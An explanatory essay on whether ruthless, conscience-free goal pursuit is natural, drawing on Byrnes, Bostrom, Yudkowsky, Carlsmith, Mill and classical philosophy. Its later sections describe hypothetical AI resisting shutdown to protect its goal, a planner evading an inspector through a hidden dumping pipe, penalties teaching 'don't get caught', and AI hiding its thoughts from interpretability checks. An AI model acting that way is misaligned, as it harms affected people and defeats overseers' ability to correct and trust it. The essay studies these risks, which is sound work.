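# Whether single-minded, amoral goal pursuit is natural, and how to describe agents without conscience

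## The question, and the kind of agent it concerns

Some agents choose effective means to their goals and give no weight to anyone else's interests in themselves. Philosophers and biologists have long asked whether such agents are natural, citing tyrants, predators, parasites and people who seem to feel no guilt. Since the early 2000s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have asked the same about machines, which are now the subject of the liveliest debate. The factual part of the question is whether skill at reaching goals comes with indifference to others unless something intervenes. The moral part is what anyone can fairly say against an agent that has no conscience to appeal to.

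Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to lie, cheat and steal "by default" whenever that benefits it, and to be indifferent to whether anyone, including its programmers, lives or dies. By "by default" he means in the absence of techniques that nobody has yet invented. His critics find this starting point strange. Commenting on his earlier essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), a reader called topherhunt objected that Byrnes was treating ruthlessness as the natural state of a thinking being and kindness as a lucky addition, although the minds people actually know are curious, playful and attached to particular persons and places.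 On this view, the purely ruthless maximizer is a rare pathology, and anyone who calls it the default needs to justify that claim. Byrnes expanded his reply into the 2026 essay, where he concedes that ruthless sociopathy would be a very odd thing to expect of some random object, but maintains that he has a specific reason to expect it of one kind of AI.

### Goals, means and restraint

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to one's goals, whether or not those goals are good. A doctor who picks the right dose to cure a patient and a poisoner who picks the right dose to kill one are equally rational in this sense (the comparison is Kant's).

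A system is goal-directed if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it selects actions for their effect on some outcome. It need not be conscious or have feelings. A rough check is to block the system's usual route. Gravity alone explains why water behind a dam rises until it spills over. But when a rat meets a closed door and tries another corridor, the easiest way to predict which one is to know where the food is. AI writers often call a strongly goal-directed system a "consequentialist" agent, which Byrnes describes as a system that has what amount to desires about the future and searches for actions that would fulfil them. This use of the word is unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism.

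A single-minded agent is one whose choices all serve one narrow goal. The definition specifies "narrow" because even a very moral person with many interests can be described as maximizing a single function, if her preferences are consistent in certain ways. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Byrnes imagines an AI without anything like human social feeling that wants both X and Y, and asks whether one desire would eventually wipe out the other. He thinks it wouldn't, and gives the example of a utility function built on logarithms, in which each further unit of X or Y counts for less than the one before. In the simplest version, the agent's score is log X + log Y, and an hour of work yields one unit of either. With ten hours to spend, an even split scores log 25, a split of six and four scores log 24, and a split of nine and one scores only log 9. So the agent, which has no conscience and a single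 utility function, divides its time equally between two goals and has no reason ever to stop doing so.

Conscience, or moral restraint, means holding back from harm for the sake of others or of a norm, even when the harm would benefit the agent and go unnoticed. Prudential restraint means holding back only because the agent would lose something it wants by causing harm. The two can look identical from the outside for years. Byrnes contrasts people who take pride in following a norm with an agent that follows it only while doing so benefits it on balance, and that keeps looking for a violation that would benefit it more.

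In the comments on the 2026 essay, Byrnes tries to isolate the first kind of motive with a case that has no incentives in it. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter Beth in a house cut off by a blizzard, and nobody will ever learn what happens there. Alice can torture Beth out of curiosity, go and do the dishes, or try to make her last moments comfortable. Byrnes predicts that more than nine in ten people in Alice's position would comfort her. The commenter he was answering replied that parental instinct makes the case too easy, which seems right. An agent that cared nothing for Beth might well do the dishes too, because torturing her would gain it nothing. Walking away is therefore poor evidence of conscience, and it would be more informative to see how small a gain would persuade Alice to torture Beth.

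A person can also have a real conscience that covers only some others. When a commenter listed Caesar's conquest of Gaul, the Belgian Congo and factory farming as evidence that people care little about others, Byrnes answered that a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not what anyone means by a ruthless sociopath. "Ruthless" here means willing to do whatever works, regardless of what it does to others. It does not imply a wish to harm them, and many people who wish to harm their enemies are not ruthless in general.

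### One goal, efficiency and the lack of conscience

Writers on this subject often conflate three properties: having a single goal, pursuing goals efficiently, and lacking a conscience. An agent can have any one of these without the others.

A stamp collector has sold her house and lost her friends for the sake of her collection. The one stamp she still needs is in a neighbour's unlocked drawer, and the neighbour would never miss it, but she does not take it. She has a conscience, and it still seems fair to call her single-minded, because honesty limits the means she will use without giving her anything further to pursue. A strict reader may nonetheless count honesty as a second goal. She may also be bad at bidding in auctions, so a single-minded agent need not be an efficient one.

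The callous drifter, her opposite, has no conscience and no fixed goal. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay describes an intelligent sociopath who is "just out to get some kicks", does not care whether he helps or hurts anyone, and learns how to get whatever he currently wants. That might be prestige one month and a new group of people to toy with the next. He may be very good at getting what he wants in the short term but quite bad at anything that takes ten years.

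A chess program pursues a single goal efficiently and has no conscience, but people don't worry about it because it can only make chess moves, which injure no one. Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless AI to play chess or design computer chips. The danger from an agent with these three properties therefore depends on its reach, meaning how far the actions open to it affect other beings. The AI dispute concerns systems that would have a very long reach. Much confusion comes from arguing that a system is harmless because it lacks malice, or dangerous because it is single-minded, without considering what it is able to do.

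### Amoral, immoral, and neither

Morality does not apply to a falling stone, even one that kills a man, because the stone makes no choices. An amoral agent does make choices, but moral considerations do not in themselves motivate it. If it considers that an act would hurt someone, it does so only to predict what will happen next, such as whether the victim will scream or call the police. An immoral agent can understand moral considerations and respond to them, but acts against them. For example, a clerk who robs the till, knows that it is wrong and has an excuse ready is immoral.

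The three differ in what would change their behaviour. A push will move the stone, and a change in costs and benefits will change what the amoral agent does. The clerk might return the money because he learned that the shopkeeper could not pay her rent, even if he faced no penalty for keeping it. If he keeps it anyway, he is immoral rather than amoral because he is capable of being moved by her hardship.

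An amoral agent can know a lot about morality. It might predict people's moral judgements better than most people can, and use those predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could sincerely judge an act to be wrong and have no motivation at all to avoid it. Those who think the judgement itself includes some motivation say that such a person uses "wrong" only as if in quotation marks, to report what others think.

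Some systems fall between the stone and the amoral agent. One is A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, which Byrnes jokes seems "rather maniacally obsessed with graph traversal". A* fits the single-minded part of the description, but the callous part doesn't apply because the algorithm has no information about anyone it could hurt. Calling A* or the chess program amoral wouldn't be false, but it wouldn't tell us much.

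Ethicists also distinguish moral agents, whom others can properly hold to moral requirements, from moral patients, whose interests count morally. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. An "amoral agent" is an agent in the sense that it acts for goals, but whether it is also a moral agent is an open question.

### Five test cases

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from human ones, alongside an AI whose overriding goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel. He considered both possible, and together they illustrate his point that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. Later in the paper, he supposes that well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing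 the goal system, and that the resulting AI turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

In Bostrom's paper, single-mindedness is as much a hoped-for protection as a danger. He proposed giving a superintelligence one clear top goal, friendliness. He argued that an agent with such a goal has reason to keep it, just as anyone who truly cares about you also wants to go on caring about you. He added that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal at all.

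*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, gives a slightly different history. It credits the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list. It explains that paperclips suited the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they stir no feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. Many readers thought the lesson was that people might give an AI the wrong instruction. According to the entry, Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant a system whose builders aim at one goal but whose internal processes end up pursuing another, which looks arbitrary to any human. More careful instructions would fix the problem those readers had in mind, but not this one.

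On either reading, the story illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast about paperclips. The single goal, the great competence and the missing conscience are assumptions of the story, so it is not evidence that real systems will combine them. Some people think a real AI could end up with a goal as worthless to humans as paperclips, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

The second case is a cat with a mouse. The cat hunts well, and it may catch and release the mouse several times before killing it, which would look like cruelty in a person. But the cat is far from single-minded. It also sleeps, mates and defends its territory, and a mother cat tends her kittens. The mouse can suffer and is plausibly a moral patient, though hardly anyone thinks the cat is a moral agent.

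A virus is closer to the stone. It has no brain and chooses nothing, but we can predict much about it by asking what would spread more copies, because natural selection has favoured the variants that spread. It also didn't need a designer. Venkat Arun, writing about the paperclip story, recalls a hypothesis that some viruses began as pieces of a cell's own genetic material that escaped and began replicating independently. If a virus counts as having a goal, its only goal is to spread copies of itself. Many would say it has no goal, and that biologists talk as if it did only for convenience.

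The human psychopath is the hardest case to classify. Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness, lack of guilt and, on most measures, impulsive antisocial conduct. "Sociopath" is an informal near-synonym that people use loosely. In the discussions under his two essays, Byrnes says about 1 percent of people are sociopaths, while another participant says about 10 percent. A psychopath usually has many goals and can talk about right and wrong as fluently as anyone. Whether he is amoral or immoral depends on whether moral considerations motivate him at all, even if he overrides them, and this is partly a question for psychologists.

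The last case is a company that maximizes profit. On paper this is its only goal, and it may pursue it with more skill and patience than any of its employees could. The company has no feelings, so it cannot pity a competitor it ruins. But it consists of people, most of whom have consciences and some of whom will refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. Bostrom denies that corporations are integrated enough to count as "intellects". If he is right, a ruthless company may be better described as a set of rules under which ordinary people do ruthless things than as a ruthless agent, and others can hold its directors and shareholders to account.

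## What "natural" can mean, and whether it excuses anything

Byrnes calls ruthlessness the default for one kind of AI, while his critics call it a rare pathology among minds. Both are claims about what is natural, but perhaps in different senses. John Stuart Mill complained in *Nature*, an essay published posthumously in 1874, that "nature" and related words had acquired so many meanings that they led to much bad philosophy and even bad law. Arguments about agents without conscience use "natural" in at least six senses.

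### Six senses of the word

In the widest sense, a thing is natural if it is part of the physical world. Mill defines the nature of a thing as all its powers and properties, and Nature as the sum of these for everything that exists, so everything real is natural in this sense. This includes human products, since a ship floats by the same laws as a tree blown into the water by the wind.

Mill's other main meaning of "natural" is narrower and covers only what happens without deliberate human action. In this sense, a wild strawberry is natural and a bridge is not. A domestic cat falls somewhere in between, because people have long bred cats, but the cats' ancestors hunted mice without encouragement.

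A biologist who calls a trait natural may mean that evolution produced it and that it is common among living things. A trait can meet one condition without meeting the other. Echolocation, for example, evolved, but few animals have it.

"Natural" can also mean the default, which is what happens when nobody takes special steps to get something else. Mill noticed that people loosely use the word this way when they call a man naturally dull although he has made himself intelligent by study. It is hard to decide which steps count as special. Children learn to talk only if someone talks to them, yet most people would say that talking comes naturally to humans, because they regard being spoken to as an ordinary part of childhood. Mill counted education as a special step, so he concluded that selfishness is natural to people and that courage, cleanliness and justice are artificial. He allowed that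 sympathy is natural too, but thought that without training it produces only a shared selfishness, in which people are kind to two or three others and unfair to everyone else. Some of his evidence is worthless, such as the Victorian claim that "savages are always liars". But even with better evidence, his conclusion would depend on treating moral teaching as a special step rather than as part of a normal human life.

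This difficulty is worse for AI, because a trained system has no untouched state to compare it with. Byrnes's own default assumes today's methods of building AI.

Some writers on AI call a trait "natural" if it fits how a competent agent works. Their main example of a trait that doesn't fit is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On green* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". Yudkowsky's example is a machine that fetches coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it is off, so if it plans well, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Its builders might try to cancel that reason by also rewarding shutdown, but if the reward is too large, the machine has a reason to get itself switched off, and if it is too small,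 the machine still guards the switch.

Yudkowsky reports that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a formula that avoids both outcomes and failed to find one. He compares building a corrigible AI to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then asking it to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky overrates how much MIRI's failure reveals about how hard the problem is. Calling corrigibility "anti-natural" is not a criticism here, since many people who worry about AI want it to be corrigible and fear what comes naturally to a capable planner.

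In the last sense, "natural" means normal or healthy for a thing's kind, as when a vet says that a dog's gait isn't natural. Philippa Foot built a theory of ethics on this idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak needs deep, strong roots because of the way oaks live, so an oak with feeble roots is defective, whatever anyone wants from it. If a disease weakened the roots of every oak in a country, they would all be defective, because the standard isn't statistical. Foot applied the same reasoning to behaviour. A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective as a wolf. Humans depend on being able to trust and help one another, so a person who sees no reason to keep a promise is defective as a human being.

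The table below shows whether it is natural, in each of the six senses, for the paperclip maximizer, the cat, the virus, the psychopath and the company to pursue their goals without regard for those they harm.

| Sense of "natural" | Paperclip maximizer | Cat with a mouse | Virus | Human psychopath | Profit-maximizing company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the physical world | Yes, if anyone built one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
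| Not made by humans | No | Yes, though breeders have shaped cats | Yes, outside laboratories | Mostly, though upbringing may contribute | No |
| Evolved and common among living things | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps evolved, but uncommon in people | No |
| The default outcome | In dispute | Yes | Yes | Not for most children | Depends on the law and the owners |
| Fits competent agency | Yes, if Yudkowsky is right | Hardly applies | Does not apply | In dispute | In part: scruples can cost sales, but so can a bad name |
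| Healthy for its kind | No living kind to judge by | Yes | Doubtful | No, on Foot's view | No living kind to judge by |

Some disagreements about what is natural are only about words. One person might call the paperclip maximizer unnatural because engineers would have to build it, and another might call it natural because it would run on ordinary physics, without disagreeing about any fact. Similarly, a biologist might call psychopathy a natural human variant while a follower of Foot calls it an unnatural condition, and both might be right. But two biologists would be disagreeing about a fact if they disputed whether selection favoured psychopathy or merely failed to remove it.

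Byrnes and topherhunt are partly talking about different things. topherhunt drew on the curious and affectionate minds that people know, which are evidence of what is common among living things and perhaps of what is healthy for humans. Byrnes was making a claim about the default for a kind of machine. Both claims could be true, but the two disagree about whether familiar minds are good evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

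In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives another example of this mixture. The AI researcher Paul Christiano says that normal people who found that some creatures disliked their way of helping would try a different way. Byrnes agrees, but he attributes this to a reward signal in the human brain that makes other people's approval pleasant, even when it is only imagined, and he doubts that an AI without such a signal would share the intuition. So someone who says deference comes naturally may be describing humans, while someone who calls it anti-natural may be describing a type of planner. They contradict each other only if they also disagree about how closely future AIs will resemble humans.

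### From natural to permissible

Some people have thought that being natural in one or more of these senses would make ruthlessness right, or at least excusable.

The boldest of them is Callicles, an Athenian aristocrat in Plato's *Gorgias*. He says that the weak, who are the majority, make the laws for their own benefit and teach everyone that it is unjust to take more than an equal share. He thinks nature shows that it is just for the stronger to rule the weaker and have more, because this happens among both animals and states. His examples are the Persian king Xerxes, who invaded Greece, and Xerxes' father, who invaded Scythia. Callicles isn't an amoralist, because he insists that the strong man has justice on his side.

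The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* breaks Callicles' argument into steps. We can learn what is naturally just by observing nature. We should look where moral conventions have no hold, which is among animals and between states. There, the strong dominate and exploit the weak. It is therefore naturally just for the strong to rule the weak and have more than they do. The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

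Socrates first challenges Callicles' use of the word "stronger". The many are together stronger than the gifted few, so Socrates infers that by Callicles' own standard their laws are naturally good. The many believe that justice is equality and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, so nature and convention agree. Callicles then has to explain that by "stronger" he meant more intelligent and braver. Later, Socrates attacks his choice of evidence, saying that friendship, order and justice hold heaven and earth together and that Callicles would have noticed this if he had paid more attention to geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Persian kings are also odd examples, because both expeditions were notorious failures.

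Socrates never objects to deriving morality from nature, only to how Callicles does it. This seems a weak position, because if ethics depends on the universe being orderly and friendly, every parasite is evidence against it.

David Hume raised a more basic objection in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that moral writers move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Callicles would need a further premise, such as "whatever the strong do when no convention restrains them is right". That premise restates his conclusion, and observing animals could not support it. Likewise, if biologists found that most animals were gentle, that alone would not make gentleness right.

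Foot disagrees with Hume here, because on her view someone who knows that an oak has bad roots knows a fact and an evaluation at once. Her view doesn't support Callicles, because by her standard a man who tramples on others is a defective human being. Conquerors are harder for her to explain, since some of them lived splendidly and left many descendants. To call them defective, she needs an idea of human flourishing that includes more than success and reproduction, and critics doubt that facts about the species can supply one. Her standard gives no reason to call a healthy cat defective, and it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, because the machine doesn't belong to a living kind.

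Baruch Spinoza also began with animals. In chapter 16 of his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), he wrote that nature determines fish to swim and big fish to eat small ones, so the big fish eat them by the highest natural right. He meant that a thing has a natural right to do whatever it has the power to do. A fool who follows his appetites therefore has as much natural right as a wise man who follows reason, and is no more bound to live wisely than a cat is bound to live like a lion.

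Spinoza's "right" does not oblige anyone to give way to the strong. The small fish has the same natural right to escape, or to drive the big fish off if it finds enough allies. A paperclip maximizer that could turn the earth into factories would have a natural right to do so, and people would have a natural right to dismantle it while they could. Appealing to natural right could not settle the conflict, because whoever has the power to act has the right to.

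Spinoza did not recommend living this way either. He thought that people are wretched and insecure while each follows his own appetites, and that they therefore pool their power under common laws. He thought no one can act justly or unjustly until such laws exist. He also thought that an agreement binds people only while it is useful to them, so the restraint he describes is closer to prudence than to conscience.

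Mill makes a similar point about the advice to follow nature. In the physical sense, nobody can do anything else. A man who eats his dinner and a man who swallows poison both obey natural laws. Someone crossing a river on a narrow bridge without a parapet should attend to the laws of balance, but if he falls in, he is still obeying the law of gravity. The sensible advice is to study nature, but that only helps people choose means, and it is as useful to Kant's poisoner as to his doctor.

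If "nature" means the course of things without human interference, Mill thinks the advice to follow nature is both irrational and immoral. It is irrational because people act in order to change that course, even when they only dig a garden or put on a coat. It is immoral because natural causes do almost everything that courts hang or imprison people for, and do it every day. They kill every living thing, often after long pain, and they starve whole districts. Mill thinks Alexander Pope's question, "Shall gravitation cease when you go by?", is a fair rebuke to anyone who expects mercy from a falling rock. But the same reply would not excuse a man who kept firing a cannon while his neighbour walked past, and killed him.

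People more often use "natural" as an excuse than as a justification. Mill rejects the excuse because, he argues, almost every bad action has a natural motive. He suspects that people who accept it are being lenient about temptations they feel themselves. They are harshest towards offenders whose minds they can't imagine, sometimes without asking whether those offenders deserve blame at all. That seems a useful warning for anyone judging psychopaths or machines.

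Mill does allow "unnatural" a small role in judging guilt. Most people would feel a strong repugnance at torturing someone, so a man who does it anyway shows cruelty strong enough to overcome that feeling. This reasoning fails if he never had the feeling, and Mill would then count the act's unnaturalness against him only if he were to blame for lacking it. A psychopath who has never felt the repugnance may be terribly cruel, but his cruelty doesn't prove that he had a conscience and overrode it.

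The biologist T. H. Huxley applied a similar argument to evolution in his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893). He argued that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist. Evolution may explain where good and bad impulses came from, but it gives no reason to prefer the good ones. He also warned that "the fittest" sounds like "the best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, he wrote, the fittest plants there might be lichens. Huxley concluded that ethical progress requires people to fight what he called the cosmic process rather than imitate it.

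An obvious objection is that human sympathy evolved too, so the fight is between two parts of nature. Huxley granted that, strictly speaking, morality belongs to the general process of evolution. This didn't weaken his argument, which never required morality to come from outside nature. A gardener still has to decide what to grow, even though she and the weeds she pulls up are both products of evolution.

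### Deep atheism and green

One can accept all of this and still wonder how far to trust the natural world. Carlsmith describes two attitudes to that question. He calls the first "deep atheism" and associates it especially with Yudkowsky. In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), he explains that an ordinary atheist denies that a good mind made the universe, while a deep atheist also mistrusts things that other people rely on instead, including nature and intelligence. If no good mind made the world, there is no general reason to expect what exists to be good. Nor is there a general reason to expect cleverer agents to be kinder, if intelligence only helps them reach the goals they already have.

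Deep atheism goes beyond Hume's rule about "is" and "ought", which would hold even in a paradise, because it includes an expectation about what the world will be like. Carlsmith explains this expectation with a box of sand. If a good outcome is something as specific as a sandcastle, someone who shakes the box should not expect to find one. She should not expect anything especially bad either, only sand. He notes that this reasoning depends on what she values. If all she wants is an absence of suffering, the box will almost certainly satisfy her. Evidence can also quickly outweigh the starting expectation, as when Carlsmith points to his car even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars.

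The attitude can also affect how people read the evidence. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected beetles for small populations, and the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked at the paper Yudkowsky cites and did not see that result. He accepts other grim cases, such as wasp larvae that eat living caterpillars from the inside. But he doesn't think they show that people should always be on guard, since vigilance takes effort and some parents and institutions are reliable.

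Yudkowsky does trust human values, which are as much a product of nature as the wasps are. In *On green*, Carlsmith uses this point against deep atheists who dismiss every appeal to nature as a fallacy. He argues that unless they give up on ethics, they too must take guidance from some part of the natural world, even if only their own hearts.

Carlsmith uses "green" for the contrasting attitude of respecting what already exists and hesitating to remake it. The name comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which green is the colour of nature. His model is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who could send the rain elsewhere but lets it fall. People who don't share the attitude tend to reinterpret it as something they already accept, such as a warning that ecosystems are complicated and meddlers are usually ignorant, or advice not to waste effort on what nobody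 can change. Carlsmith thinks green includes such concerns but goes beyond them.

Carlsmith imagines someone casually cutting down an ancient redwood for timber. It seems wrong to him, and the reason he is left with is a kind of respect that he can't define and admits may be confused. When he looks up at the tree, he isn't thinking of a vaccine the forest might contain, the pleasure the tree gives visitors or the animals that depend on it, and he doesn't believe it is conscious. The philosopher G. A. Cohen has a related idea, that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing just because it exists, even if they could replace it with something better. Carlsmith adds that people enjoy encountering what they don't control, as in love, conversation and surfing. None of this requires believing that everything natural is good.

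Green runs into trouble when it treats nature as a guide, because a person could also draw lessons from ants that raid the nests of other species, carry off the pupae and raise them as workers. Carlsmith thinks the deeper problem is that nature gives no guidance at all, because it includes too much. Cutting down the redwood would be as natural as its growth. He also thinks green makes people too modest in their hopes for the future. In a story by Yudkowsky, the Lord of Dark complains that wizards talk about "Equilibrium" only when they don't want to bother helping anyone.

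This kind of respect doesn't require trust. Carlsmith imagines meeting an emissary from a civilization billions of years old, whose values may be nothing like ours. He would fear it and judge it by his own moral standards, but he would also want to listen and perhaps learn from it. He excludes abusers and exploiters from this further regard, which presumably rules out an attacking paperclip maximizer, however impressive.

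In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen treats deep atheism mainly as a stance that people acquire through experience. A parent whose child dies of cancer may come to feel that the universe is harsher, even though their estimate of infant mortality hasn't changed. Nielsen calls himself an "optimistic cosmist". He grants that the universe looks indifferent or even hostile, but finds it astonishing that it allows creatures as small as humans to understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe. His examples include immune systems and courts of law. He acknowledges in a footnote that anyone able to wonder about this must already live in a universe that permits it. Human success is therefore poor evidence of how friendly universes generally are, although the friendly places are still real.

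Nielsen also asks whether "friendly" and "hostile" are parochial ideas produced by the history of mammals. A shark feels little that we would recognise as empathy, and an amoeba even less. But he speculates that something like mammalian friendliness might emerge wherever evolution runs long enough, as a winning strategy that grows out of brutal competition. He says that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism.

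## Whether rational goal pursuit is ruthless by default

Byrnes's case for expecting ruthlessness starts from the engineering question of where a very capable AI would get its competence. He doesn't base it on the "true core nature of intelligence", which he says is beyond his expertise.

### Where competence comes from

The argument of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* has four premises:

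1. An AI that could run new companies for years without help, or found new sciences, would achieve things that random actions almost never achieve. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, or it imitates skilled humans.
3. A search of this kind uses any means available and gives no weight to anything that its objective leaves out.
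4. Imitating humans can't take an AI far beyond what humans know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would be ruthless by default.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A clod of earth isn't ruthless, but it doesn't found companies either.

Byrnes uses "search" mainly to mean two families of methods. In reinforcement learning (RL), engineers reward a program when things turn out well, and it learns to take the actions that led to reward. In model-based planning, a program predicts the result of each available plan and picks the plan with the best one. He expects future "brain-like" AI to combine the two. He thinks imitation explains nearly all the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which developers first train to predict human text. A system that can predict what a decent person would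 write next can also write it, so it picks up some of that person's restraint along with the skill.

Several readers asked how Byrnes knows there are only two explanations. He grants that programmers can also write expertise in by hand, as the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue did, but he thinks this has the same upper limit as imitation. His other argument is that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is decent evidence about the methods of 2026 but weaker evidence about methods nobody has thought of yet. One commenter questioned the division, because people often change their minds when something surprises them, and this looks like neither imitation nor a search for a desired outcome.

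Byrnes supports the third premise by appealing to the experience of people who built RL agents and planners before LLMs took over the field. He thinks they would say that these programs, when they work at all, are ruthless unless someone goes out of their way to prevent it. He cites a 2020 DeepMind article on "specification gaming", in which an AI system satisfies the wording of its objective without doing what its designers meant. He doesn't assume a perfect planner, since a program can make many mistakes and still pursue only its objective.

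### A planner with no term for harm

Suppose a planning program schedules work at a chemical plant, and its score is the share of orders that leave on time. Under plan A, 90 percent of orders leave on time and nobody gets hurt. Under plan B, the plant saves time by emptying used solvent into the river that supplies a town, and 91 percent leave on time. The program picks B because B scores higher, not out of hostility toward the town. It may even predict correctly that people there will get sick, but illness doesn't affect its score.

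One repair is to subtract a penalty *k* from the score of any plan that poisons the river. Plan B then scores 0.91 − *k*, which is less than plan A's 0.90 whenever *k* is more than 0.01. A penalty of 0.02, equal to two late orders in a hundred, is enough to make the program choose A. This small penalty protects the town here, but the program would still poison the river for a gain of 0.03.

A bigger difficulty is applying the penalty. Suppose the program's builders can subtract points only when an inspector finds solvent in the river. If the inspector catches half of all dumping and the penalty is a full point, plan B scores 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41, far below plan A. But the program can search for ways to avoid the inspector. Under plan C, the plant dumps the same solvent through a buried pipe. Laying the pipe delays a few orders, so the score before any penalty is 0.905, but the inspector would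 find the pipe only once in ten thousand times.

| Plan | No penalty | Penalty of 0.02 for harm | Penalty of 1 for detected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no dumping | **0.90** | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B: open dumping | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| C: dumping through a hidden pipe | 0.905 | 0.885 | **0.9049** |

The program picks plan B with no penalty, plan A with a penalty for harm, and plan C with a penalty for detected harm. Raising the penalty for detected harm from 1 to 10 lowers plan C's score only to 0.904. That penalty has to exceed 50 before the program picks A, and no penalty is large enough to make it do so if it can find a pipe that no inspector would ever discover.

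Byrnes calls algorithms of this kind "ruthless-ifiers". Trainers want an AI to learn the rule "it's bad to lie", but they can penalize only the lies they notice, so the search turns the rule into "it's bad to get caught lying". Similarly, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to make the human's happiness as likely as possible, which forcibly drugging the human would do. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever they see a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to end up wanting people to notice it following the rules, but taking no pride in the rules themselves.

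One commenter replied that a planner scores its own internal picture of the future, which could include learned ideas such as loyalty or keeping a promise. If the scheduling program scored plans by whether it would be poisoning anyone, as it understood poisoning, it would reject plan C no matter how well the pipe was hidden. But the commenter also noted that a long search tends to find plans that score highly on the program's idea of loyalty without being loyal, because the search exploits errors in that idea as readily as errors elsewhere in the program's model.

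Another commenter hoped that overseers could read an AI's internal workings. Byrnes answered that if overseers found a scheming AI, deleted it and trained another in the same way, they would get another schemer. If they instead used the readings as a training signal, they would teach the AI to hide its thoughts. His first answer assumes that the training produces schemers, which the commenter doubted. The second is harder to rebut because it applies to any detector that trainers use to penalize the AI.

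The chemical plant example also assumes that a harmful plan scored highest, which indifference to harm doesn't guarantee. If a program randomly scores a thousand plans, ten of which would hurt someone, a harmful plan will score highest only 1% of the time. To conclude that indifference is dangerous, one needs a reason to think that harmful plans are often among the most effective.

### What intelligence leaves open, and what most goals need

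Bostrom offers such a reason in two steps. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. J. Dmitri Gallow illustrates it in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) with a superintelligence that wants only to dance the Macarena and another that wants to reshape the earth into a tetrahedron.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while the weak version holds that each pairing is possible in at least one environment. In a world where a stronger power destroys every machine whose only goal is making paperclips, a clever paperclip maximizer might rewrite its own goal if a surviving successor with mixed aims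 would make more paperclips than a destroyed machine. Great intelligence and that particular goal would not stay together in such a world, so the strong version is false there, but the weak version can still be true.

Both versions of the orthogonality thesis are claims about what is possible. Most intelligent machines might still turn out kind, even if some could be otherwise, so the thesis doesn't show that an AI *will* have a worthless goal. It does count against the hope that greater intelligence will correct a bad goal by itself, since a more intelligent system could pursue the same goal more effectively.

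*The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* rejects the thesis and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Decision theory builds in this separation by using independent variables for what an agent knows and what it wants. The objection is fair, since a mathematical convenience doesn't show how minds develop. But the thesis requires only that many combinations of intelligence and values are possible, and some programs do keep the two separate. Engineers could improve the scheduling program's model of the river without changing its scoring rule. It is less clear whether knowledge and values can be separated in an AI that acquires both in the same training process.

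Bostrom's second step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same means. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have certain "basic drives". Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain these drives with the paperclip maximizer. Like Yudkowsky's coffee machine, it has a reason to keep itself running, and it has the same reason to keep its goal and to acquire matter and energy, since it predicts that having more of them would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom's list of convergent means also includes better thinking and better technology. Even a purely intellectual goal might lead a machine to seek resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture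 about prime numbers, might consume the earth to build computers for the job.

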